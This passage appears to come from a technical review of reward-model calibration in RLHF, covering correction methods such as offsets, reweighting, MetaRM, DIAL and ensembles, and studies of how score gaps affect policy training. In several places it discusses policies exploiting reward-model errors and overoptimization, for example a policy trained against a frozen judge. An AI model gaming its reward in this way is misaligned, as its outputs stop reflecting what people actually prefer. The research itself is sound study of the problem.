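Zhu and colleagues make a stronger assumption when they calculate Skywork's mismatch by category. They derive the target for every category from the same pair of overall ratings, although the Gemma model may be better at some tasks than others. Across six groups of prompts from their correction dataset, the mismatch ranged from 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 for factual questions. This variation may reflect real differences in the policy's abilities as well as errors in the reward model.

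### Correcting one policy's scores with an offset

A temperature would be a poor correction for Skywork, because it would move the predicted 79% win rate toward 50% but probably not below it. Zhu and colleagues instead add a constant to all of the overvalued policy's scores, chosen so that the predicted win rate matches the expected one. If every score gap between the Gemma model and GPT-4o-mini were 1.32, which predicts 79%, an offset of about −1.65 would change each gap to −0.32, which predicts 42%.

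To apply the correction to new responses, the researchers retrained the reward model. They had both policies respond to 20,000 prompts, scored the responses, added the offset and labeled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained the reward model on these labels for one epoch. The only new human information in the labels is the difference between two Arena ratings. The reward model's scores determine everything else, including which of the Gemma model's responses still win.

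The labels also leave out the probabilities that the offset was meant to correct. In the example with equal gaps, GPT-4o-mini's response would win all 20,000 comparisons, although people should prefer it only 58% of the time. Real gaps vary, so the actual labels were less extreme, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that retraining will produce gaps of the right size.

Skywork's mismatch degree fell from 0.639 to 0.03 on the two policies used for the correction, so the method reached its target. More informatively, Skywork's predicted win rates also moved closer to the expected ones for two policies left out of the correction, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and mistral-large-2402.

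The method also slightly improved ranking accuracy. Average accuracy on RM-Bench was 0.74 points higher than with the original reward models and 0.64 points higher than with training on uncorrected labels, which is the fairer control. Against that control, the gain ranged from zero for Mistral to 1.5 points for Skywork. RM-Bench has designated correct answers, so this gain isn't evidence of better calibration to preference shares.

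In another experiment, the researchers corrected Skywork with different pairs of policies and found a correlation of 0.75 between mismatch degree and improvement on RM-Bench. They recommend using the mismatch degree to judge when a reward model needs correction. However, every pair with a mismatch degree above 0.5 included the SimPO version of Gemma, so the larger gains could be specific to that model's responses.

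Training on real human choices worked less well in their experiments. Training Skywork on 55,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena reduced the mismatch degree only to 0.459 and cut RM-Bench accuracy from 69.9% to 60.4%. The researchers point out that such datasets have too few comparisons involving the overvalued policy. Most of the accuracy loss came from safety and chat prompts, where Arena users may not prefer the answers that the benchmark marks as correct.

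The correction also changed how style relates to the preference labels. Emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in preferred responses as in rejected ones before the offset, and 0.6 times as often after it. Bold text also changed from favored to disfavored. Zhu and colleagues see this as evidence that the offset reduces reliance on superficial patterns. But if most emojis come from the Gemma model, any correction that makes its responses lose more often will lower the emoji ratio. If the reward model learns to penalize emojis in general, it could undervalue another policy whose emojis people like.

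The Arena ratings change as users add votes. Later ratings narrowed the Gemma model's deficit from 57 points to 38, which raised its expected win rate from 42% to 45%. A correction based on the later ratings gave nearly the same RM-Bench average, 71.4% instead of 71.5%.

Zhu and colleagues also used the corrected Skywork model to choose training data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the resulting policy scored 74.5% on the most lenient measure, compared with 72.3% for a policy trained with the original Skywork model. They report one result for each policy and don't estimate how much the scores would vary between training runs.

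### A frozen judge during mathematical training

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tracked calibration throughout a training run. Their reward comes from a judge, a language model of about 26 billion parameters that their company, FuturixAI, adapted to answer multiple-choice questions with probabilities. The judge reads a math problem and a response, without the reference answer, and gives a probability that the final answer is correct. They averaged its output over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then applied Platt scaling fitted to 1,024 labeled responses from four other models. They kept the judge and the fitted curve fixed during training.

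The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 256 responses at each of 100 training steps, or 25,600 in total. The researchers checked every response against an answer key but used only the judge's probability as the reward. They repeated the experiment with a "softmax judge", which is based on the same underlying language model and takes its probabilities directly from that model's next-word predictions. The last row of the table comes from a separate 50-step run on harder problems.

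| Judge and problems | Average reward minus share correct | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted judge, all training problems | −4 to −6 points | 7.4% |
| Softmax judge, all training problems | −9 to −13 points | 14.1% |
| Adapted judge, hard problems only | +11 points | 11% |

In the first run, the adapted judge slightly underestimated the policy's accuracy, by about the same amount throughout. The average reward did not rise relative to the share of correct answers, which it should have done if the policy had learned to exploit the judge. The judge therefore stayed calibrated after the switch from the four earlier models to Qwen3-1.7B and as training changed Qwen3-1.7B.

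The labels in this study come from answer keys, not human preferences. The results show that a reward that predicts whether a mathematical answer is correct can stay calibrated when the policy changes, but they provide no evidence about how often people prefer one response to another. A confident tone or attractive formatting can sway people's preferences without affecting whether an answer matches the key.

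The policy also changed only moderately. Its accuracy on held-out math problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, and its responses became about a quarter longer. Longer training might expose errors that this run didn't. The policy trained with the softmax judge reached 75.5%, and the 1.3-point difference was not statistically significant. The study used one small policy and one training run per reward. Each judge was tested on responses from the policy it had trained, so the two ECE values come from different responses.

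Changing the problems affected calibration more than training did. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran the hard-problem experiment on the 1,758 training problems that the starting policy solved in at most three of eight attempts. The adapted judge gave an average probability of 28% that the answer was correct, but only 17% of answers were. They attribute this overconfidence to the Platt scaling, which they had fitted on problems of mixed difficulty.

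The share of correct answers alone could produce an error in this direction. In the data used for Platt scaling, 36% of answers were correct. Suppose a response gets a calibrated probability of 50% on that data, and its features are equally informative on harder and easier problems. The right probability for a response with the same features would be 27% where only 17% of answers are correct, and 81% where 70% are correct. A fixed curve would then overestimate accuracy on problems the policy usually fails and underestimate it on problems the policy usually solves, even if the policy never learned to exploit the judge.

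## Trials of methods for keeping scores calibrated

A reward model's scores can have the wrong scale, the wrong offset for some kind of response, or the wrong order. Rescaling, for example with a fitted temperature, can fix only a wrong scale. Suppose people's choices would justify scores of 2, 1 and 0 for responses A, B and C. If the reward model gives them 4, 2 and 0, the order is right and halving every score corrects the gaps. If it gives them 2, 1 and 1.5 because C is long, a developer has to subtract 1.5 from the scores of long responses. If it gives them 1, 2 and 0, and no obvious feature separates A from B, the reward model has to learn something new about the responses.

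Researchers have tried several remedies for the other two faults, but most of the trials measured ranking accuracy or the quality of the trained policy, not calibration.

### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

The most direct remedy is to have people compare responses from the current policy. Bai and colleagues did this in 2022. Roughly once a week, they used crowdworkers' comparisons of responses from the newest policies to update the reward model and the policy, then gave the updated policy to the crowdworkers for the next round.

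Crowdworkers preferred the resulting policies to those trained on the fixed dataset. Anthropic's own reward models also rated more of the responses in the new comparisons as high-quality, but this is weaker evidence because those models had the least data on high-scoring responses.

Extra data could have improved the policies even if the old policies had generated it. To rule this out, Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment that held dataset size and other training settings fixed, and they cite it as further support for iterated training. This experiment compared how good the policies were. Anthropic's calibration curves came from the earlier data, so they can't show whether weekly updates kept the score gaps accurate.

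New labels can repair all three faults if some of the comparisons are between responses from the current policy and responses from older ones. In a comparison between two of the current policy's responses, an error common to all of its scores cancels.

A trained policy also tends to give less varied responses, which makes each label less informative. Dou, Liu and colleagues (*MetaRM*, 2024) drew two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and found that the spread of the gaps between the two responses' scores narrowed as training progressed. Ackermann and colleagues counted the distinct meanings among 20 responses to the same prompt. The average count fell from 11.9 after ordinary reinforcement learning to 11.3 after a longer procedure that retrained the reward model twice.

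If people prefer one response 80% of the time, about 10 judgments are enough to put that share two standard errors from an even split, but at 55% it takes about 400. A developer can get more informative pairs by sampling from several versions of the policy, though some of those responses will be off-policy.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues avoid new labels by giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble what the new policy writes. They multiply the loss on each comparison of A and B by

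weight = [P_new(A) × P_new(B)] / [P_old(A) × P_old(B)],

where P_new(A) is the probability that the new policy writes A in reply to the prompt, and P_old(A) is the same probability for the old policy.

In the earlier example, the reward model can't tell sound responses, which beat a fixed reference 80% of the time, from polished errors, which beat it 40% of the time. Polished errors rise from 10% of the old policy's responses to 50% of the new policy's. Because the reference stays the same, only the other response affects the weight, which is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for a sound response and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a polished error. The weighted share on the old data is

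0.9 × 0.56 × 80% + 0.1 × 5 × 40% = 60%,

which is the new policy's true share. The reward model's gap over the reference falls from 1.15 to 0.41, and nobody has had to label anything new.

Weighting the comparisons makes the estimate less precise. Among 1,000 old comparisons, the 100 with polished errors carry half the total weight, so the estimate is only about as precise as one from 360 unweighted comparisons.

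The method becomes unreliable when the new policy often writes responses that the old one almost never wrote. If only one in 1,000 of the old policy's responses were polished errors, each would have a weight of 500. About 37% of datasets with 1,000 comparisons would contain none, and the weighted share would then be 80%, as if such errors didn't exist. With exactly one, the estimate would be about 40% or 90%, depending on a single rater's choice. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues derive grows in proportion to the largest weight, so if that weight is ten times larger, keeping the bound the same requires roughly 100 times as many comparisons.

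Weights for real text can be enormous. If the new policy makes every token of a 50-token response 1.2 times as likely, the whole response becomes about 9,100 times as likely, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 83 million. In their language-model experiments, the researchers therefore raised each weight to the power of 0.001 and limited the largest ratios. A pair whose original weight is 10^40 times another's then gets at most about 10% more weight. The researchers describe this setting as close to averaging the probability ratios over tokens. In their chatbot experiments, which had 106 tokens per response, a true average over both responses would need an exponent of about 0.005, so their weights were flatter than a true average would have made them.

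They alternated between training the policy and retraining the reward model on the reweighted comparisons. After each round, they made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. They used a public reward model with 8 billion parameters instead of human raters to label the training pairs and judge the results. The table gives each policy's win rate against the reference responses in the dataset.

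| Task and policy | Standard reinforcement learning | Reward model retrained twice |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three training runs, and the others report one each. With the language model GPT-4.1 nano as labeler and judge, the summarization win rate of Pythia 1B rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. It is doubtful that reweighting caused most of the large gains on summaries. In a separate set of single runs, standard training reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Changing only the reference for the KL penalty, while keeping the original reward model, reached 67.5%, which is about two thirds of the full method's gain over standard training.

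The remaining 4 points could come from the weights or from retraining itself. A newly trained reward model may make different random errors, so a policy that has learned to exploit the old errors would lose that advantage. Retraining with equal weights would separate these explanations. In another test, the win rate varied between 70.0% and 74.4% for exponents from 0.001 to 0.03, with no clear trend, so stronger weighting didn't reliably help. The researchers used the full weights only in their small two-dimensional example, where the retrained reward model ranked the current policy's samples more accurately.

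None of these results concern calibration, and the gold model's labels contained no disagreement, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

### Adapting without new labels

Some methods use the new policy's responses but no judgments of them. Each needs an assumption to replace those judgments.

If the new policy's responses have become more alike, people will divide more evenly between them, and a calibrated reward model's score gaps should narrow. Dou and colleagues instead interpret the narrowing gaps as a loss of ability to tell responses apart, and assume that the reward model should separate the new policy's responses more widely. A correction that widened a gap from 0.2 to 1 would raise the predicted preference from 55% to 73%. If people still split 55 to 45, the correction would have added an error of 18 percentage points.

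At each training step, the method first shifts the reward model's parameters slightly in the direction that widens the score gaps between new responses. It then uses the shifted parameters to calculate an update that reduces the Bradley-Terry loss on the old human comparisons, and applies that update to the original parameters. The aim is to learn most from old comparisons that also help separate new responses. The measure of separation uses the absolute size of each gap, so it contains no information about which response people would prefer.

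Human evaluators compared the policy from each round with the supervised starting policy on 100 prompts per task. The table shows how often they preferred the trained policy, with ties counted separately.

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 63% | 65% | 57% |
| 3 | 72% | 69% | 63% |
| 4 | 68% | 65% | 77% |
| 5 | – | – | 69% |

Each decline in the last round is small enough to be due to chance, but GPT-4 also rated that round's responses lower on all three tasks. In the dialogue experiments, reward scores kept rising in round 4, so overoptimization had probably returned. Dou and colleagues conclude that developers still need human or GPT-4 evaluations to know when to stop.

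Evaluators preferred the best MetaRM policy to one from ordinary reinforcement learning, by 67% to 5% on helpfulness and 54% to 27% on summaries. The comparison favors MetaRM because the researchers chose its best round. The reward model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons stayed about the same. The gaps between its scores for new responses became more spread out, as intended, but the researchers didn't compare those gaps with how often people preferred one response to the other.

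DIAL, the method in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025), relies on a different assumption. It trains the reward model to represent labeled "source" responses and unlabeled "target" responses in the same way internally. One part of the network learns to tell the two sets apart, and the rest learns to prevent this while still fitting the human choices on the source responses. The method assumes that good target responses will end up represented like good source responses, so that the learned preferences carry over.

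Wu and Choudhury tested this on several kinds of shift. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% for the shift from English to translated responses, and from 67.1% to 70.3% for the shift from formal to informal text. With ten labeled safety comparisons, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. On long student essays, the rank correlation with human grades rose from 0.51 to 0.56, still far below the 0.86 of a reward model trained on essay grades.

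They also trained a policy with reinforcement learning on 227 prompts, some of which it should answer and others refuse, and adapted the reward model to the policy's current responses after every pass. The policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. A language model judged whether each response complied, so the trial had an objective target but used no human preferences.

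Matching the reward model's representations of the two policies' responses can fail if the policies write different proportions of good and bad responses. For example, the old policy might write polished errors 10% of the time and the new policy 50%. If training makes the two distributions of representations identical, at least 40% of the new policy's responses must be polished errors that the reward model represents like the old policy's sound responses. Successful matching would therefore make the reward model score those errors too high.

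Wu and Choudhury acknowledge a similar shortcut. If the labeled task is to pick the vegetable from a list of fruits and the new task is to pick the fruit from a list of vegetables, a reward model could match the two foods while learning only to avoid fruit. They also prove a bound on errors in the new domain, but the bound uses the distance between the responses themselves, while DIAL reduces the distance between internal representations. The distance between representations can be zero even when people's preferences in the two domains are opposite.

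Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, give the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal values the policy computes as it processes a response. An added layer combines these hidden states with the reward model's own representation and gives them more weight as training continues. After each policy update, the method takes several responses to the same prompt, labels the highest-scoring one as preferred to the lowest-scoring one, and trains the added layer and the scoring layer on that pair. It therefore assumes that the response the reward model scores highest is already better than the one it scores lowest.

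This assumption is risky for calibration, because the training label marks the preference as certain even when people are evenly divided. Hidden states may help the reward model detect a change in the policy, but they don't show whether people like the change.

A second loss term trains the reward model to give only a few responses high scores relative to the rest. It first standardizes the scores for each prompt, so doubling them all doesn't change the loss. With four responses, the loss is lower when one stands out and the other three are equal than when two score high and two score low. This could push apart the scores of two responses that people like equally. Huang and colleagues argue that random errors cancel on average when the true scores are equal, but this argument doesn't cover persistent errors, such as a preference for a confident tone.

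The method did improve both the policies and the ranking. On AlpacaEval 2, a policy based on Llama 3 8B had a raw win rate of 38.2% with the method, compared with 30.2% with a fixed reward model. Retraining only the scoring layer, without hidden states, gave 31.8%, and replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 26.4%. The reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback's AI-labeled test pairs rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%, depending on the policy.

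Huang and colleagues describe the resulting rewards as "well-calibrated" because their average followed a similar trend to the fixed reward model's but stayed higher. The average can't establish calibration, because higher rewards could mean better responses, wider gaps or more overestimation. Distinguishing these would require human choices between the responses.

### Removing a length bias afterwards

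Developers who know which feature a reward model overvalues can correct its scores without retraining it. If the feature is length, they can score many responses, fit a curve of average score against length, and subtract the curve's value at each response's length from that response's score. A local regression, which fits a separate trend around each length, allows for a length bonus that levels off in very long responses.

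For example, the fitted trend might add 0.5 to the score for every 100 words. Response A has 300 words and a score of 2.0, and response B has 150 words and a score of 1.6. The original gap of 0.4 predicts that people choose A 60% of the time. A's extra length accounts for 0.75, so the corrected gap is −0.35, which lowers the prediction to 41% and ranks B above A.

This estimator needs no human labels because it assumes that longer responses are no better on average. If half the trend reflects real quality, the right gap is about 0.03, which predicts 51%, and the full correction makes the prediction 10 points too low. With some human choices, developers can estimate the right amount instead:

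P(people choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × gap − c × length difference))).

Here a corrects the scale, and c corrects the excess credit for length. If people value the extra words as much as the rescaled scores imply, c is zero.

Huang and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning made the responses of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct 43% longer. It raised the model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 10.2 points, but its length-adjusted win rate by only 6.4. The adjustment removed more than a third of the apparent gain, which suggests how much length can matter. But it applies to a language-model judge, so the result doesn't show that correcting a reward model's scores for length would match them to human preference shares.

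A length correction fitted on one policy's responses can also fail on another's. If the old policy rarely wrote more than 300 words and the new one writes 800, the correction has to be extrapolated. CHARM adds one constant to all of a policy's scores, so it doesn't require measuring any feature of the responses, but it can't adjust that policy's long and short responses by different amounts.

### What an ensemble can detect

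An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same responses. The models usually differ in their random starting values or in the order or selection of their training data. Their scores tend to diverge where the training data leave the right score uncertain.

Suppose five ensemble members score an oddly formatted response −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 points above a reference, and all five score a polished but wrong response 1 point above it. Both responses have an average gap of 1, which predicts that people choose each over the reference 73% of the time. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the first gap to −0.4 and leaves the second at 1. If people actually choose the polished response 40% of the time, its prediction is still 33 percentage points too high, and the ensemble doesn't reveal the error because its members agree.

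The penalized score isn't calibrated either. A gap of −0.4 predicts that people choose the oddly formatted response 40% of the time, but the members' disagreement is only a reason for caution and doesn't show that people dislike that response. Averaging the members' predicted probabilities instead of their scores gives 67%. This correction is smaller, but unlike the penalty, it is meant to predict human choices.

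Adding members to an ensemble can't remove an error that they all share. In the earlier example of two reward models trained on halves of the data, the true gaps had a variance of 1, the shared error had a variance of 0.5, and so did each model's own error. The table gives results for responses with an average estimated gap of 2, which predicts an 88% preference.

| Members | Average true gap | People who choose the higher-scoring response |
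|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 71% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 76% |
| Unlimited | 1.33 | 78% |

Five members achieve most of the possible improvement, but even an unlimited number leaves the ensemble 10 points overconfident.

Even reward models from different developers can share errors. Averaging the five public models that Zhu and colleagues tested would still give the SimPO version of Gemma a win rate of about 70% over GPT-4o-mini, compared with the expected 42%. The models' wide disagreement would have shown a developer that the scores were uncertain, but averaging would have left most of the error in place.

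Ackermann and colleagues cite three projects in which training with ensembles produced better policies, though they point out that ensembles don't address distribution shift directly. The ECE values for ensembles in *RewardUQ* come from a fixed benchmark, so they don't show whether ensembles stay calibrated to human choices as a policy changes.

### Matching the method to the fault

The table compares the methods by the labels they need and the faults they could repair if their conditions hold.

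| Method | New human labels | Faults it can repair | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | A small set from the current policy | Scale | The order is already right |
| Length correction or offset for one policy | None, or a small set to fit the correction | Offset | Developers know which responses the scores overvalue |
| Fresh comparisons | Many, repeated as the policy changes | Scale, offset and order | The pairs are varied and include other policies |
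| Reweighting | None | Scale, offset and order | The old policy often wrote similar responses |
| MetaRM | None | Order | Wider gaps on new responses are justified |
| DIAL | None | Offset and order | Matching representations also matches quality |
| Policy hidden states | None | Order | The reward model's extreme picks are right |
| Ensemble | None | Errors that differ between members | The members don't share the important errors |

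A developer can find out which fault matters with far fewer labels than retraining requires. People could judge 1,000 pairs, each with one response from the old policy and one from the new, and the developer could fit

P(people choose the new response) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × gap + b))),

where the gap is the new response's score minus the old one's. If a is well below 1 but positive and b is near 0, the scores mainly need rescaling. A clearly negative b means that the reward model overvalues the new policy's responses as a group. If most preference shares lie between 30% and 70%, the standard error of b is roughly 0.07, or less than 2 percentage points of predicted preference.

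If *a* is near zero or negative, the score gaps no longer indicate which response people prefer, as happened with OpenAI's most heavily optimized summaries. The developer then needs to retrain the reward model on many more comparisons of this kind, or return to an earlier policy whose responses the reward model could still rank.

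## Whether better calibrated scores train better policies

### How the size of a score gap affects training

The ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength β reweights the starting policy by exp(score / β). For two responses to the same prompt, this means that

odds of writing A over B = starting odds × exp(gap / β).

Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to write A and B, β is 0.5, and 62% of people prefer A, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. The ideal policy then writes A 73% of the time. If an overconfident reward model gives a gap of 1, the policy trained on it writes A 88% of the time. Its average response is better, because people prefer A, but it has moved further from the starting policy than the strength of that preference justifies. Measured by the true reward minus the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, doubling the gap loses more than half of the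 possible gain from training.

Doubling β would undo this error exactly. A developer who tries several values of β and keeps the best one may therefore correct a wrong scale without measuring calibration. But no single β can correct an uneven distortion. If the score gaps are right on coding prompts but twice as wide as they should be on creative writing prompts, a β that suits one kind of prompt is wrong for the other.

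Like best-of-N, direct preference optimization (DPO) uses only the order of the scores within a prompt. It trains the policy on pairs of responses by making the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. If a reward model labels the pairs, a score gap of 0.1 produces the same label as a gap of 5.

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the policy writes several responses to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

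| Scores of four responses | Scores after standardizing |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0, 1, 2, 6 | −0.99, −0.55, −0.11, 1.65 |

Doubling every score has no effect on training, but widening only the top gap does. The third response scores 2 in both the first and last rows, yet training encourages it in one and discourages it in the other. Standardizing also discards useful information, because four nearly tied responses produce as strong a signal as four clearly different ones. Training therefore doesn't benefit when a reward model correctly scores responses almost equally because people are evenly divided between them.

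### When a policy's responses get nearly equal scores

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly a policy improves under different reward models. They focused on reward variance, the variance of the scores of a policy's responses to the same prompt. It equals half the average squared score gap between two independently drawn responses. If the scores are on a log-odds scale, a variance of 0.5 means a typical gap of 1, which predicts a 73% preference for the higher-scoring response, and a variance of 0.01 means a typical gap of 0.14, which predicts 54%.

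"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to variance^(−1/3), where the variance is that of the reward model's scores across the policy's responses. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer, all else equal. The result holds for both the true reward and the reward model's own score, and for reward models of any accuracy. Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can have low variance, because it can give almost the same score to everything the policy is likely to write and have large score gaps only for responses the policy almost never writes.

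Variance depends on the scale of the scores, since multiplying them all by ten would multiply the variance by a hundred. The proof assumes scores within a fixed range, and in their experiments Razin and colleagues first put all reward models on a common scale. Low variance then means that this policy's responses receive scores that are close together compared with the reward model's usual spread.

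Low variance in reward scores can also be correct, because people may be nearly evenly divided over which of a policy's responses is better. Training with a calibrated reward model will then be slow. A reward model that exaggerated the differences could train the policy faster, but part of that speed would come from overstating how much people agree.

A reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. Razin and colleagues prove that this matters by constructing two reward models, each of which gives a high score to a different good response and the same low score to all others. A policy learns quickly from one of these models if it sometimes writes that model's high-scoring response, but can take arbitrarily long if it almost never does.

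An experiment tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. ArmoRM stood in for human raters as the gold model. The trained reward models differed in how much of their data came from the policy itself. Another reward model ranked responses exactly as the gold model did, but with smaller gaps between their scores.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
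|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold ranking with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the reward model with compressed gaps raised the gold score more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a less accurate reward model raised the gold score faster than training on the gold model. With longer training, the gold score leveled off sooner under the less accurate models and sometimes fell.

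After one epoch, the improvement in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. These correlations exaggerate the contrast, because the comparison included a perfectly accurate model built to have low variance. Among the models trained in the ordinary way, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The compressed model is better evidence because it ranked responses perfectly, so only the size of the gaps between its scores can explain why it did worse than models that made ranking errors.

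In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model depended on the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest score variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own scores. It was also inaccurate, so the gold scores did not rise to match. Wide score gaps speed up training toward the responses a reward model scores highly, even when those responses are worse.

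### Errors that slow training and errors that speed it up

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, examined which wrong scores do damage. In the simplest version of their model, training without a KL penalty changes the log probability of each response, up to a constant shared by all responses, at the rate

(probability of the response) × (its score − the policy's current average score).

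Suppose a policy writes an excellent response with a true reward of 1 in 1% of cases, a mediocre response with a reward of 0.8 in 20%, and bad responses with a reward of −1 in the rest. The average reward is −0.62. The formula gives a rate of 0.28 for the mediocre response and 0.016 for the excellent one, so the policy first learns to write the mediocre response. As its average reward approaches 0.8, the excellent response's advantage falls to only 0.2. This is multiplied by a very small probability, so progress nearly stops.

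If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a score of −1, only the excellent response scores above average, and the policy moves toward it directly. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the excellent response is rare enough at the start. They sort errors by their effect on training:

- **Harmful:** a bad response scores above the best one, so the policy learns to write it. A bad response that is common and gets a middling score is also harmful, because it can delay progress.
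- **Harmless:** a bad response gets the wrong score but still scores below the policy's average, so training usually makes it less likely anyway. Errors on responses the policy almost never writes are harmless too, at least for a while.
- **Helpful:** a common, mediocre response scores too low, which keeps the policy from settling on it.

A calibrated reward model would avoid the helpful errors along with the harmful ones, so it could train a policy more slowly than a miscalibrated one. The advantage of the error is speed, though, and it depends on the policy finding the excellent response. The proof uses exact gradients, which account for every possible response. In practice, a policy learns only from the responses it samples, and if it never sampled the excellent one, the error would only teach it to stop writing the mediocre one.

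The effect does occur in language models. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success led it to learn both. People would presumably prefer a half-correct response to a wrong one, so accurate preference scores would also give partial credit. The result did not hold for every pair of constraints, and partial credit sometimes worked better.

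They also used the theory to define a "harm-aware" ranking accuracy, which doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if the rejected response still scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, again with ArmoRM as the gold model. The adjusted measure usually predicted the improvement in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Shang and colleagues reported similar trends when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, so a high score on that benchmark was weak evidence that a reward model would produce a good policy. With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, which makes small differences between measures hard to interpret.

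### More accurate judges, worse policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar split between accuracy and policy quality in creative writing. They studied generative reward models, which are language models that read two responses and write a verdict instead of scoring each one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of stories ranked by Reddit votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the gold judge's verdicts. "Answer-only" judges gave a verdict directly, and "thinking" judges reasoned in writing first.

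The thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. The researchers then used both kinds of judge to train policies with DPO on newly written pairs of stories. In seven of eight comparisons, the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak Elo score, as rated by the gold judge. Across all eight, policies trained with answer-only judges peaked an average of 126 Elo points higher. Policies trained with thinking judges also lost more of their peak rating by the end of training, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

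A judge's accuracy did not reliably predict the quality of the policy it trained, even between versions of the same judge from one training run. A thinking judge agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of a fixed set of pairs after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even among judges already larger than the policy.

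People probably would not prefer the stories from the answer-only runs by as much as the gold judge does. The gold judge is also an answer-only model, from the same family as the judges it favored, so it may share their preferences. Raychev and colleagues had a different language model compare 80 pairs of stories from two of the eight settings. The gold judge's Elo gaps imply that the answer-only policies would win about 69% and 82% of comparisons in those settings, but they won 43% and 63%. In one setting, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories began with the same line.

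The answer-only judges were trained by supervised fine-tuning and the thinking judges by GRPO, so the study doesn't show that reasoning made the judges worse at training policies. It also doesn't test calibration, because DPO received only verdicts. Even if a judge correctly recognized a 55% preference, the training data would reflect how weak that preference was only when the verdict changed with the order of the stories and the researchers dropped the pair.

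### What the 2024 studies measured

Two studies from 2024 had already compared reward-model measures with the policies that resulted. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, included ECE among their measures, which makes theirs the most direct test of whether calibration predicts policy quality. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies. For every pairing, they optimized a policy against the proxy and measured how much of the possible gain in gold score the policy achieved.

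With five responses per prompt, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.66 with policy quality for best-of-N and 0.67 for reinforcement learning. For expected calibration error (ECE), the correlations were 0.17 and 0.06.

This is evidence that ECE is a poor way to choose among reward models, but calibration had little chance to affect the results of this experiment. Best-of-N selects the highest-scoring response, regardless of the size of the gaps between scores. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so the ideal policy would always write the highest-scoring response, whatever the scale of the scores. An appendix tests KL penalties of up to 0.1, but only examines accuracy, not ECE. The gold standard was also another reward model, and its ranking determined the preferred response in every pair, so ECE measured how well score gaps predicted agreement with that ranking, not how people's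 preferences were divided.

Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy didn't consistently become more predictive when measured on the policy's own responses. This seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' experiments, where reward models that were accurate only on other sources' responses trained policies badly. The difference may come from how each group made its reward models imperfect. Randomly reversed labels should harm a model's ranking of responses from every source, while a lack of on-policy training data mainly harms its ranking of the policy's own responses.

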